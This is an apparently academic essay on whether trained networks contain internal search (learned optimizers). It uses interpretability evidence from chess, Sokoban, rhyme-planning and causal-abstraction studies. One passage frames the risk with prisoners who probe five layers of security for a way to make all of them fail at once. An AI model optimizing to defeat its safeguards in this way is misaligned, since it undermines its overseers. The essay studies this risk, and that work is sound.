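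### A classifier with 1,000 labels

An image classifier with 1,000 labels usually ends with a layer that scores each label, and the program returns the label with the highest score. The labels are the candidates. If an experimenter raises the score for "teapot" above all the others, the program returns "teapot", whatever is in the photograph. The design doesn't require an earlier layer to determine the label first. The classifier can therefore meet all four conditions, although Hubinger and colleagues give image classifiers as an example of networks that generally don't optimize.

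To exclude the classifier, we would need another condition. Requiring a system to produce its own candidates would exclude both the classifier and the scoring loop, because programmers chose the classifier's 1,000 labels and the loop's 11 candidates in advance.

We could instead require one objective that applies to all the candidates. The last layer of the classifier has a separate list of weights for each label. To score a label, it multiplies the numbers that describe the photograph by that label's weights and adds up the results. We can see this as 1,000 different formulas or as one formula applied to 1,000 lists. In the second case, the photograph determines which lists score well, just as b determines which x scores well in x² − bx. So this condition doesn't clearly exclude the classifier.

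A more promising condition is that the score has to predict what would happen if the system gave that output, though this is too strict for search in general. A route planner meets the condition because it scores a route by how long the drive would take. The classifier's score for "teapot" reflects the evidence that the photograph shows a teapot, not the effects of answering "teapot", so the condition excludes the classifier. There is good reason to exclude it when discussing learned optimizers, since that worry is mostly about systems that choose outputs for their effects. But the loss x² − bx doesn't predict the effects of anything, and neither does the loss in a program that tries out curves to find the one that best fits some measurements. The condition separates planning from other searches, and we would need a different reason to deny that the classifier searches at all.

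It may be better to count the classifier as containing a search and ask how much of its computation the search accounts for. Suppose the earlier layers take 4 billion multiplications and pass 2,000 numbers to the last layer. Scoring 1,000 labels then takes another 2 million multiplications, about one part in 2,000 of the total. Nearly all the computation happens before the network has any labels to compare, so the search explains very little of its ability to recognize a teapot. In the scoring loop, all the computation goes into scoring and comparing candidates. A system can therefore contain searches of different sizes, and the useful question is which of a network's abilities depend on one.

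### People

Matthew Barnett objected that the 2019 definition seems to leave out human beings, because presumably no part of the brain explicitly stores an objective function that the person then tries to maximize. He added that the failures Hubinger and colleagues fear don't require a search. In a simple game with keys and chests, a small network can learn to go to the nearest key without comparing plans, and it will act just like a system whose objective is to collect keys. Barnett suggested talking instead about *malign generalization*, where a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended objective doesn't.

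One reply was that people sometimes optimize explicitly, for instance when they are trying to get out of debt. The writer imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks about escaping all day. Carol would walk out through an open door but never plans anything. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on his escape for the other hour. Psychologically, Bob is much more like Carol, but he is nearly as dangerous to the prison as Alice. Five layers of security that each work 90 per cent of the time have a 99.999 per cent chance of holding Carol, because she can escape only if all five fail by chance at the same time. Bob and Alice look for a way to make all five fail at once. On this view, a system is dangerous if explicit optimization for a bad goal explains an appreciable part of what it does.

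A researcher who sided with Barnett answered that the definition still affects which remedies people try. Someone who relies on it might build tools for finding a stored objective in a network's weights, and those tools might not work on a system like Bob.

The causal test is easier for people to meet than the definition seems to be, because it requires scores only in a particular choice, not one objective behind all of a person's choices. Someone deciding between two flats may weigh the rent against the noise, and may change their mind on hearing that the neighbours have moved out. This is only weak evidence about what happens in the brain, because hearing the news changes many things besides any score. But it suggests that people can meet the conditions during some decisions even if they don't meet them for most of the day.

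### Look-ahead in a chess network

Any network that outputs the highest of several scores can pass the test at its last layer, as the classifier does, so researchers have to look for candidates and scores in earlier layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) did this with Leela Chess Zero in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The complete chess engine searches by exploring possible continuations, giving more attention to moves that seem promising or lead to good positions. It then plays the move it has explored most.

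Jenner and colleagues left this search out and studied only the network that proposes moves, which still has a rating of more than 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network had learned in training to match the results of such searches. It could have done this by looking ahead, or by recognizing from the pattern of pieces what a search would choose.

They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In a typical one, the player gives up a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player then delivers checkmate. The network has 15 layers, with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. They used *activation patching*, replacing the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered board where the original move was no longer as good. They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that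 the network gives to the right move.

The square that matters most in the middle of the network is often one that the player will move to on the following turn. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50 per cent into 13 per cent. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the square of the immediate move, averaged 0.55. One part of layer 12 often carries information from the later square back to the square of the immediate move. Setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also read the player's move on the following turn from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained network.

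The network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, which is good evidence of at least one candidate. Jenner and colleagues point out that they studied a single line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which one might call search.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for such a comparison in the same network. He used 609 puzzles in which two lines were roughly equally good and the network gave each a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the first move in one line consistently made the other line more probable, and patching the square of the player's later move often did too. The network therefore seems to represent two candidates, and the later moves in each affect how it chooses between them.

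This is weaker evidence that the network compares moves internally than it may seem, because the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1, so anything that makes one move less probable makes the others more probable. The two lines may not interact until the last layer, where they compete in the same way as labels in a classifier. Cruz also found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, but says he can't determine whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

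Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move either. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the network would output at each layer if the later layers added nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranks first at some earlier layer but the final output is a different move. Signs of look-ahead were about the same in these puzzles as in those the network solves. The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position. In 97.0 per cent of these puzzles, that estimate is higher for the position after the winning move than for the one after the move the network chose.

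Sandmann and colleagues got these estimates for the positions that follow each move. There is no evidence that the network had computed them when it chose its move, so they may not be scores in the sense of the test. The network may therefore not have rejected the candidate with the better score, even though it appears to have done so.

A later experiment in the same paper comes closer to changing a score. The network's last few layers favour safe moves over aggressive ones, but the winning move in these puzzles usually involves a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had missed before and failed 129 that it had solved before. The network's choice of move therefore depends on how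 much weight safety gets, as it would if safety were part of an objective. But the shift affects all the moves at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether each line of play has its own score that could be changed separately.

### Planned rhymes

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. To rhyme with the previous line, it could wait until the last word to choose a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme early and write towards it. In an example from Anthropic, the first line ends in "grab it" and Anthropic's model Claude ends the second with "rabbit". Anthropic's researchers had guessed that Claude would write word by word without much forethought.

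In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that features for possible rhyme words became active in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed these features and activated those for another word, the line ended differently. The same intervention at other points in the text had no such effect.

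The possible rhyme words are candidates, and the intervention shows that they influence the output, but it doesn't identify their scores. Strongly activating a word's feature may raise that word's score, or it may just put the word into the plan. One could test which by changing only how well "rabbit" suits the meaning of the line and checking whether another rhyme replaces it at a predictable point.

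Researchers who study planning often don't require candidates to be scored. Hanna and Ameisen's *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* calls something latent planning only if a representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. A model with a single plan and no alternatives could satisfy this strict definition. They also found no general planning mechanism in the models they studied. Different tasks used different circuits, and larger models had more of them.

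*What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the coming rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. *Where's the Plan?* studied models of up to 70 billion parameters from three families and found that the location of the intervention matters a great deal. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, the experimenters patched in line-break activations from a couplet with a different rhyme and counted how often the second line switched to that rhyme.

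In Gemma-3-27B it switched in 63 per cent of samples. The 95 per cent interval was wide, from 48 to 78 per cent, because there were only five pairs of prompts. In all the other models the effect was close to zero. They kept using the last word of the first line, although the line break also contained the information. With probes alone as evidence, all three of the largest models would have seemed to plan at the line break. A state that contains information about an option is therefore not enough for the first condition, because it may not influence the choice.

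Rhyming may also be a poor task for detecting search, since choosing a word that rhymes doesn't require much comparison. Finding a path through a graph seems to require more. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) describes small networks trained from scratch to find such paths without writing out intermediate steps. They solved most problems of depth three, but their skill fell to almost nothing as the paths got longer or branched more. Their attention patterns suggest that they worked backwards from the goal. If the branches never rejoin, only one path leads back from the goal, so a network can find it this way without comparing paths.

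### Paths in Sokoban

The Sokoban network comes closest to meeting the whole test. Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To test whether the network's plans influence its actions, they built 200 levels in which the player can take a short or a long route, and 200 in which a box can be pushed along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network chooses the short route. They edited its activations to remove the short route from the plan and point the first step towards the long one.

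Edits to the last of the network's three layers made it solve the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts for the player and 80.6 per cent for the box. Edits of the same size in random directions did so in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent. The targeted edits insert a plan, however, and don't change a plan's score. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is mainly examples of it replacing a blocked or inferior route with a better one. Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative.

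Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the evaluation in the weights. The network stores its plan in *path channels*, which are grids of activations with one value for each square of the board. A high value in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. When they removed what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Part of this difference comes from the number of channels, but doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

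Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how stronger paths suppress weaker ones. In one level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right or right then down. Both routes appear in the channels at first, but within a few steps only the slightly stronger one is left. When the researchers cut the connections between the two sets of channels, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence of a comparison inside the network, well before the last layer. When they edited the strengths in the box channels by hand, in 86.3 per cent of attempts the network switched to the action they had chosen. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks that they had trained separately.

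The strength of a route works much like a score. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and both effects spread along the route. But in the scoring loop, the candidate 5 and its score of −5 are separate numbers, so an experimenter can change one without changing the other. In the Sokoban network, one activation represents both that a box might go down and how strongly the network favours this, so raising it might improve the candidate's score or add a candidate that wasn't there.

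It's also unclear what the strength measures. Training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step, so a good score should be lower for longer routes, but no number stored in the activations represents length. The network usually chooses short routes because every route grows by only a few squares in each round of computation, so the shorter one tends to connect the box and the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this timing to make the network take the longer of two paths.

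Their claim that the network is a learned optimizer rests partly on what they call its learned value function, which differs in harmless ways from the training reward. The network has candidates and a comparison that decides between them. Whether it has scores depends on whether one candidate's lead over another counts as a score. Someone could accept all their measurements and still describe the network as a set of reflexes that make paths grow and block each other.

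## Whether the objection returns when we look inside the system

To apply the causal test for search, we need to know which internal states stand for candidates and which for their scores. In the scoring loop, we can read this from the programmer's variable names. A network's activations have no names, so someone has to supply a dictionary that translates them. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that any attempt to find goals inside a model depends on what we take its internal states to mean. If we can always make up a dictionary in which a system generates and scores candidates, then every system counts as containing a search, and the objection returns.

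### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Philosophers have argued about such dictionaries for decades. Hilary Putnam claimed in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. An open system is one that outside influences such as light can reach. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next.

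We can compare a traffic light that changes every minute, from green to amber to red and back to green, with a rock that lies in the sun for six minutes. Putnam assumed that the exact physical state of such a rock never repeats, because its surroundings keep affecting it. If we call its states in the six minutes s₁ to s₆, and define "green" as s₁ or s₄, "amber" as s₂ or s₅, and "red" as s₃ or s₆, then the rock goes through green, amber, red, green, amber and red, as the traffic light does. Putnam added that the changes are causal, since the rock's state and the influences on it determine its next state.

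A rock doesn't print answers, so it can't implement a program that has to give particular outputs. Putnam accepted this, but concluded that anything with the right inputs and outputs implements every internal organization that would produce them. His conclusion applies to the halving programs. Between reading b = 6 and returning 3, a computer running the table passes through a long series of electrical states. If we label the first "candidate 0 has score 0", the second "candidate 1 has score −5", and so on, the table is a scoring loop.

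In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but thought whether something computes would still depend on an observer's interpretation.

Like the trivial loss, Putnam's labels are made to fit what the system has already done.

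### Chalmers' reply

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a real implementation must also be one that would have made the right transitions in situations that didn't occur. If an engineer switches the traffic light to red in the second minute, it turns green in the third. Putnam's dictionary covers only the six states that the rock happened to pass through. If a cloud had covered the sun, the rock would have entered a state that the dictionary doesn't label.

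Chalmers showed that this requirement is still too weak. Any system with a clock and a dial can meet it for every automaton that takes no inputs. For example, a diver's watch with a three-position ring can meet it for an automaton that cycles through green, amber and red. With the ring at position 1, we label the first three minutes green, amber and red. At position 2 we label them amber, red and green, and at position 3 red, green and amber. The labels then repeat. Whatever state we put the watch in, the correct next state follows. Turning the ring from 1 to 2 in the third minute changes the label from red to green, and the fourth minute is amber. For automata with inputs, we can assign labels in a similar way using a record of all the inputs so far, provided the outputs are right.

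He therefore also required an implementation to match the parts of a machine's state. He described the state as a list of values, such as whether each of a traffic light's three lamps is on, and required a separate physical part for each value. The parts must produce the right next state from every combination of values, including those that never normally occur. For the three lamps, there are eight combinations. In the watch, no separate part corresponds to the red lamp, because the same ring and the same clock determine all three labels.

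An implementation of the scoring loop must likewise return the lowest-scoring candidate whatever values its 11 stored scores take. Neither Searle's wall nor the table can do this.

One rejoinder is that Chalmers' dictionary can still group physical states that have nothing in common. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss two possible restrictions. We could allow only groupings that are natural in some independent sense, or require the states to represent something for reasons beyond their causal role. The first restriction needs a further theory of naturalness, and the second needs a further theory of representation.

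For neural networks, requiring separate parts may instead exclude too much. Training tends to spread a piece of information over many neurons and to use each neuron for several purposes. A network might store 11 scores in the same group of neurons, much as a chord contains several notes in one sound wave. To find the scores, we would have to allow some redescription of the activations and decide how much to allow.

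### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* formalizes the claim that a network implements an algorithm by requiring the two to respond alike to corresponding interventions. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task in which someone sees two pairs of pictures and answers yes if both pairs match or both differ, and no otherwise. A simple algorithm computes B₁, whether the first pair matches, and B₂, whether the second does, then checks whether B₁ and B₂ are equal.

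To test whether a network works this way, an experimenter uses two inputs. In the *base* input, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the right answer is no. In the *source* input, the second pair matches. Replacing the base value of B₂ with the source value changes the algorithm's answer to yes. The experimenter then copies the activations that supposedly carry B₂ from the network's run on the source into its run on the base. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of such trials in which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's.

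If the information is spread over many neurons, the experimenter first applies an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. The experimenter assigns some of these numbers to B₂, swaps them, reverses the map, and runs the rest of the network. In *distributed alignment search*, gradient descent adjusts the map to make the network's outputs match the algorithm's as closely as possible. In a network trained on the picture task, a rotation of the activations worked, although no grouping of individual neurons did.

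Even a small reversible map can turn one method into another. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes B₁ and, separately, computes the final answer directly from all four pictures. It never computes B₂, but anyone who knows B₁ and the final answer can work out B₂, because the answer is yes if the two are equal and no if they differ. A map can therefore replace the answer with B₂, and the circuit then counts as an implementation of the simple algorithm. The supposed intermediate step in the wrapper from Dewey's construction also comes from an answer the system already has.

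The interventions in this example are odd. To make the circuit act as if the first pair matched, the experimenter has to fix B₁ and replace the rule for the final answer with one that depends only on the second pair. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that many people would deny the circuit really uses the simple algorithm.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the alignment map, every suitable network implements every suitable algorithm. Their theorem has five assumptions, which are roughly these:

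1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The algorithm fits into the network, with a neuron for each of its variables in the right order and at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

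They prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, when its weights are random and its arithmetic is exact. The third assumption may fail in some networks, though they expect it to hold in practice.

A network that halves numbers from a stored table shows how the proof works. For b = 8, the scoring loop gives candidate 5 a score of −15. If we copy this score into the run on b = 6, it is lower than the winning score of −9, so the loop returns 5.

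To make the table network do the same, we build a map from its activations to a list. The activations identify b, so the map can calculate the loop's score for candidate 5, write it in one place in the list and keep b in the others. After the swap, the list contains b = 6 and a score of −15. This combination never occurs in normal use, so we can match it with activations that make the network output 5. Doing this for every combination makes the network agree perfectly with the loop.

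The table network now passes the intervention test on its "score", but only because the map calculates the score and contains the right response to changing it. The map therefore contains a scoring loop like the one Dewey put around an agent.

The theorem only shows that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps from data. They trained a small network on the picture task, using vectors of numbers as the pictures. When the maps were rotations (strictly, orthogonal maps), accuracy dropped in the third layer, which would suggest that B₁ and B₂ are no longer accessible there. With more powerful non-linear maps, the drop disappeared. These maps even reached over 80 per cent accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

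A more striking result came from language models in the Pythia family, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm records the order of the names and uses it to choose between them. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer map matched the model to the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, and even before the first step, whereas the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model improved.

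The untrained models don't meet the fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain this result. The map must have learned part of the task. When the test sentences contained names that hadn't appeared in the map's training, accuracy was low. The maps also couldn't match every algorithm in practice. For one that copies the first picture before comparing anything, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with all the maps. The paper attributes this to the maps' limited size.

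### Linear maps can mislead too

The general proof fails if the map must be linear, but some false matches remain. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. An added neuron records whether the subject is male or female but has no connections to anything later, so it can't affect the output. A diagonal direction lies halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Copying the activations along the diagonal from a sentence about a woman into one about a man also moves them along the verb direction, and the model may write "are". It then looks as though the model uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs.

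They prove that such a linear map exists whenever three conditions hold. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups, another must control the output, and the groups must be tight enough relative to how far the activations must move to change the output. They also prove a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

This also happened with a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama-3.1-8B represents whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers, which it does with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two dimensions found one that changed the answers as predicted. When the experimenters removed both dimensions, however, the model was still right 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent when they removed two random dimensions. This suggests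 that the two dimensions play little part in normal addition, although the model may be able to compensate for their loss.

### Forty-five thousand explanations

The theorems leave open how many explanations fit a network under ordinary limits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted them for networks small enough to check exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

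They first looked for *circuits*, meaning parts of the network that do the whole task alone, and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, or 45,543 in total. XOR can be computed by several quite different formulas, such as "at least one, and not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two logical formulas for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as the formulas' intermediate steps should. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

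Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from formulas rose from 8 to about 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone had 3,209 working circuits.

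Some of these explanations differ very little, since a circuit with one extra connection counts as a new one. They also come from tiny networks, and it's unclear how the numbers would change in a language model. Still, these results show that a perfect score under intervention doesn't identify a single explanation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that two models can agree exactly under interventions without that agreement showing where the lower-level model represents a variable.

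This doesn't necessarily make the distinction between search and inference empty. All the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted consist of logic gates, and none contains a list of scored candidates. If every acceptable explanation of a network includes candidates and scores, or if none does, we can tell whether the network searches without choosing one explanation. The problem arises only when some acceptable explanations include candidates and scores and others don't.

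### Regression from examples in a prompt

Explanations do disagree about transformers that learn from examples in their prompt. For example, a prompt may contain several pairs of numbers, x and y, related by an unknown straight line, followed by a new x. After training on many such prompts, each with its own line, a transformer can predict the missing y without changing its weights. Researchers have proposed that it runs an optimization algorithm in its activations, which would make it a learned optimizer.

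Suppose the examples are x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4, and we want a slope w such that y = wx. Half the sum of the squared errors has derivative 5w − 10 with respect to w, which is zero at w = 2. One step of gradient descent from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1 gives w = 1. The prediction for a new x of 3 is then 3.

We can get the same prediction without using w. First we multiply the new x by each old x, which gives 3 and 6. We then add up the old y values weighted by these products, which gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiply by 0.1 to get 3. A layer of linear attention can do exactly this calculation. Linear attention is a simplified version of the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different parts of a prompt.

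Johannes von Oswald and colleagues built on this equivalence in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023). They wrote down weights that make one linear attention layer perform one step of gradient descent, then trained such a layer from scratch. The trained and constructed layers made nearly identical predictions and responded similarly to small changes in the input. Averaging the two layers' weights, after suitable rescaling, gave a layer that worked about as well. For deeper networks, plain gradient descent matched less well, and they used a variant that also transforms the x values at each step.

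For one layer, this is strong evidence about which function the network computes. But the calculation is also a weighted sum of old answers, with more weight on examples more aligned with the new x. Both descriptions are exact, as with the running average and the division program. A single step from a fixed starting point involves no series of estimates, so there is little reason to call it a search.

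Deqing Fu and colleagues proposed a different algorithm for deeper networks in *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* (2023). The best slope in the example is 10/5, where 10 is the sum of the products xy and 5 is the sum of the squares x². The *iterative Newton method* avoids the division by improving an estimate m of 1/5, replacing it each time with 2m − 5m². Starting from m = 0.1, the next values are 0.15, 0.1875 and about 0.199. Multiplying each by 10 gives an estimate of w:

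| Estimate of w | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Iterative Newton | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with standard attention and used readouts to extract a prediction after each layer. In the middle of the network, each layer improved the predictions about as much as three Newton iterations. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match each additional layer. The transformer also did well on data for which gradient descent is slow and Newton's method is fast.

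This counts against the claim that each layer does one ordinary gradient step. It doesn't fully separate the two algorithms, because Newton's estimates in the table match those gradient descent reaches after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps. One could describe each Newton iteration as doubling the total number of gradient steps. The comparison measures how fast the predictions improve, and many algorithms could improve at the same rate.

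An intervention could distinguish gradient descent from Newton's method. Suppose someone changes the stored y values from 2 and 4 to 4 and 8 after the first estimate. Gradient descent continues from w = 1 and moves to 2.5. Newton's m doesn't depend on the y values, so its next value is still 0.15, and multiplying it by the new sum of products, 20, gives 3. Without the change, both methods would have given 1.5. But in a trained transformer, we would first have to find where the y values, w and m are stored. With an unrestricted map, we could find variables that behave however we liked.

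In *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Lingfeng Shen and colleagues questioned whether any of this applies to real language models. They pointed out that the earlier experiments used constructed weights or networks trained specifically on regression prompts, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text. They also noted that changing the order of the examples can change a language model's answer, while gradient descent on all the examples together gives the same result in any order. In tests with LLaMA-7B, putting examples in the prompt changed the model's outputs differently than fine-tuning the weights on the same examples did.

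These results are evidence against equating the two processes in language models, but they don't refute von Oswald's result for a single linear layer. Arvind Mahankali and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain assumptions about the data, the best possible layer of this kind performs one step of gradient descent. No comparable proof seems to exist for a language model trained on ordinary text. There is also no agreed standard for settling the matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes the field's scope and standards as still evolving.

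### Which limits have reasons behind them

A claim about internal search has content only if we restrict the map, and it would be circular to choose the restrictions because they give the answer we want. We can justify several restrictions for reasons that don't depend on whether a system searches.

The argument for linear maps is that a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can use a linearly stored value in one operation. If we need an eight-layer network to extract a value, the next layer probably can't use that value directly. But the assumption that networks store values linearly can be wrong. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a stricter limit, allowing only linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. This stops a map from amplifying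 a faint signal until it controls the output, although the theorem about rotations shows that false matches can occur without amplification.

A more general check is to fit a map on some inputs, then hold it fixed and test it on others, including new kinds. This is like naming a loss before seeing the outputs. If a child who compares shapes and faces uses the simple algorithm, the child should also be able to handle pairs of arrows. The map for Pythia failed such a test when the names changed. Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted match is an implementation in a minimal sense, because we can use it to control the system. They deny that every such match is a good explanation, since we usually want to predict behaviour we haven't yet observed.

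We can check what the map contributes in two more ways. If it works equally well on an untrained network, its success is little evidence of what the trained network learned. If removing the supposed variable leaves performance unchanged, as with carrying the one, the network probably doesn't rely on that variable.

The main experiments on the chess and Sokoban networks easily avoid the objection, because they intervened directly on squares of the board or on connections between channels, without a powerful map that could have supplied the missing steps. The competition between Sokoban paths was therefore in the network before anyone interpreted it.

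Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide exactly how complex a map may be. Some cases are therefore doubtful, but the map that turns a table into a scoring loop is clearly too complex, because it has to contain the loop's scores and the right response to every change in them. The single attention layer is a harder case. A simple map is enough to read its calculation as either a gradient step or a weighted sum, so we can't choose between those descriptions by limiting the map's complexity.

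## Inference described as search, and search described as inference

Statisticians write their own procedures, so we know exactly what those do, whereas the steps inside a trained network are open to dispute. Any difference between inference and search should therefore be visible in statistical procedures, but several standard inference methods generate candidates and compare their scores, and one well-known planning method treats the best plan as a fact to infer.

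### Scoring every hypothesis

Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with each value equally likely beforehand, and two tosses both come up heads. The probability of two heads under these values is 0.04, 0.25 and 0.64 respectively. The equal priors cancel, so dividing each result by their total, 0.93, gives posterior probabilities of 0.043, 0.269 and 0.688.

Statisticians call this method *enumeration*. It generates and scores every hypothesis, as the scoring loop does with its 11 candidates, but it reports all the weights, whereas the loop keeps only the best candidate. Averaging the three biases by their weights gives a probability of 0.694 that the next toss lands heads, while using only the best hypothesis gives 0.8.

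Changing a score also affects the two programs differently. If someone overwrites the 0.25 with 0.30, the program that keeps the best hypothesis still returns 0.8, but all three posterior probabilities from enumeration change, to 0.041, 0.306 and 0.653. The scores in enumeration are the answer, apart from the division at the end. The enumeration program doesn't use them to pick a hypothesis, and it never compares the distribution it outputs with any other.

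A defender of the objection could correctly point out that adding one line of code, "return the highest", would turn enumeration into a search. So the two programs do nearly all the same work, but they differ in what they do with the scores.

Enumerating every possibility soon becomes impractical. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with wet grass in their 2025 proposal for a Scientist AI. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is if it is raining, but saying how probable rain is if the grass is wet requires considering snow, sleet, sprinklers and every combination of other unstated facts. Forty unstated yes-or-no facts have about 1.1 trillion combinations. Practical inference methods therefore evaluate only some of the possibilities, and they need a way to choose which.

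### Sampling hypotheses

*Markov chain Monte Carlo*, or MCMC, wanders among the hypotheses at random and spends time on each in proportion to its posterior probability. A common version works like this for the coin:

1. The program holds one bias and picks one of the other two at random.
2. If the new bias has a higher score, the program moves to it.
3. If the new bias has a lower score, the program moves with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. From 0.8 it accepts a move to 0.5 with probability 0.25/0.64, or about 0.39, and a move to 0.2 with probability 0.0625.

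In the long run, the program spends 4.3 per cent of its time at 0.2, 26.9 per cent at 0.5 and 68.8 per cent at 0.8. It compares only two scores at a time, so it never has to compute the total of 0.93. With a trillion hypotheses, computing that total would take the most work.

MCMC generates candidates, scores them, and uses the scores to determine where it goes next. Unlike an ordinary search, it doesn't settle on the best candidate. A program that accepted only improvements would reach 0.8 and stay there, but this one leaves 0.8 on about 23 per cent of its steps.

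Even that difference depends on a single setting, which engineers call the temperature. If we lower it by raising every score to the tenth power, the probability of accepting a move from 0.8 to 0.5 falls to about 0.00008, and the sampler becomes an optimizer that hardly ever leaves the best hypothesis. Bengio and colleagues want to sample scientific theories with generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which are trained to generate objects with a probability proportional to some reward. They note that changing the temperature can help turn the same networks into approximate optimizers.

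MCMC can also get stuck, as searches do. Suppose someone reports only that 20 tosses all landed the same way. Biases of 0.2 and 0.8 make this report equally likely, and 0.5 makes it far less likely. If the program can move only to a neighbouring bias, it has to pass through 0.5 to get from 0.8 to 0.2, and it accepts the move from 0.8 to 0.5 about once in 6,000 tries. Until then, its record suggests that the bias is almost certainly 0.8. Bengio and colleagues prefer to train a network partly because of difficulties like this.

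### Minimizing a loss, now or in advance

*Variational inference* is minimization. The statistician chooses a family of distributions and looks for the member with the lowest free energy, the natural loss whose minimizer is the posterior. For the coin, we might allow only distributions that give the three biases the weights (1 − t)², 2t(1 − t) and t², for some t between 0 and 1. No value of t gives the exact posterior, but the best is about 0.824, which gives weights of 0.031, 0.290 and 0.680. A program can find it by trying many values of t or by following the slope of the free energy. The candidates are now whole distributions, and the program returns the one with the lowest free energy, so it is hard to deny that this is both inference and search.

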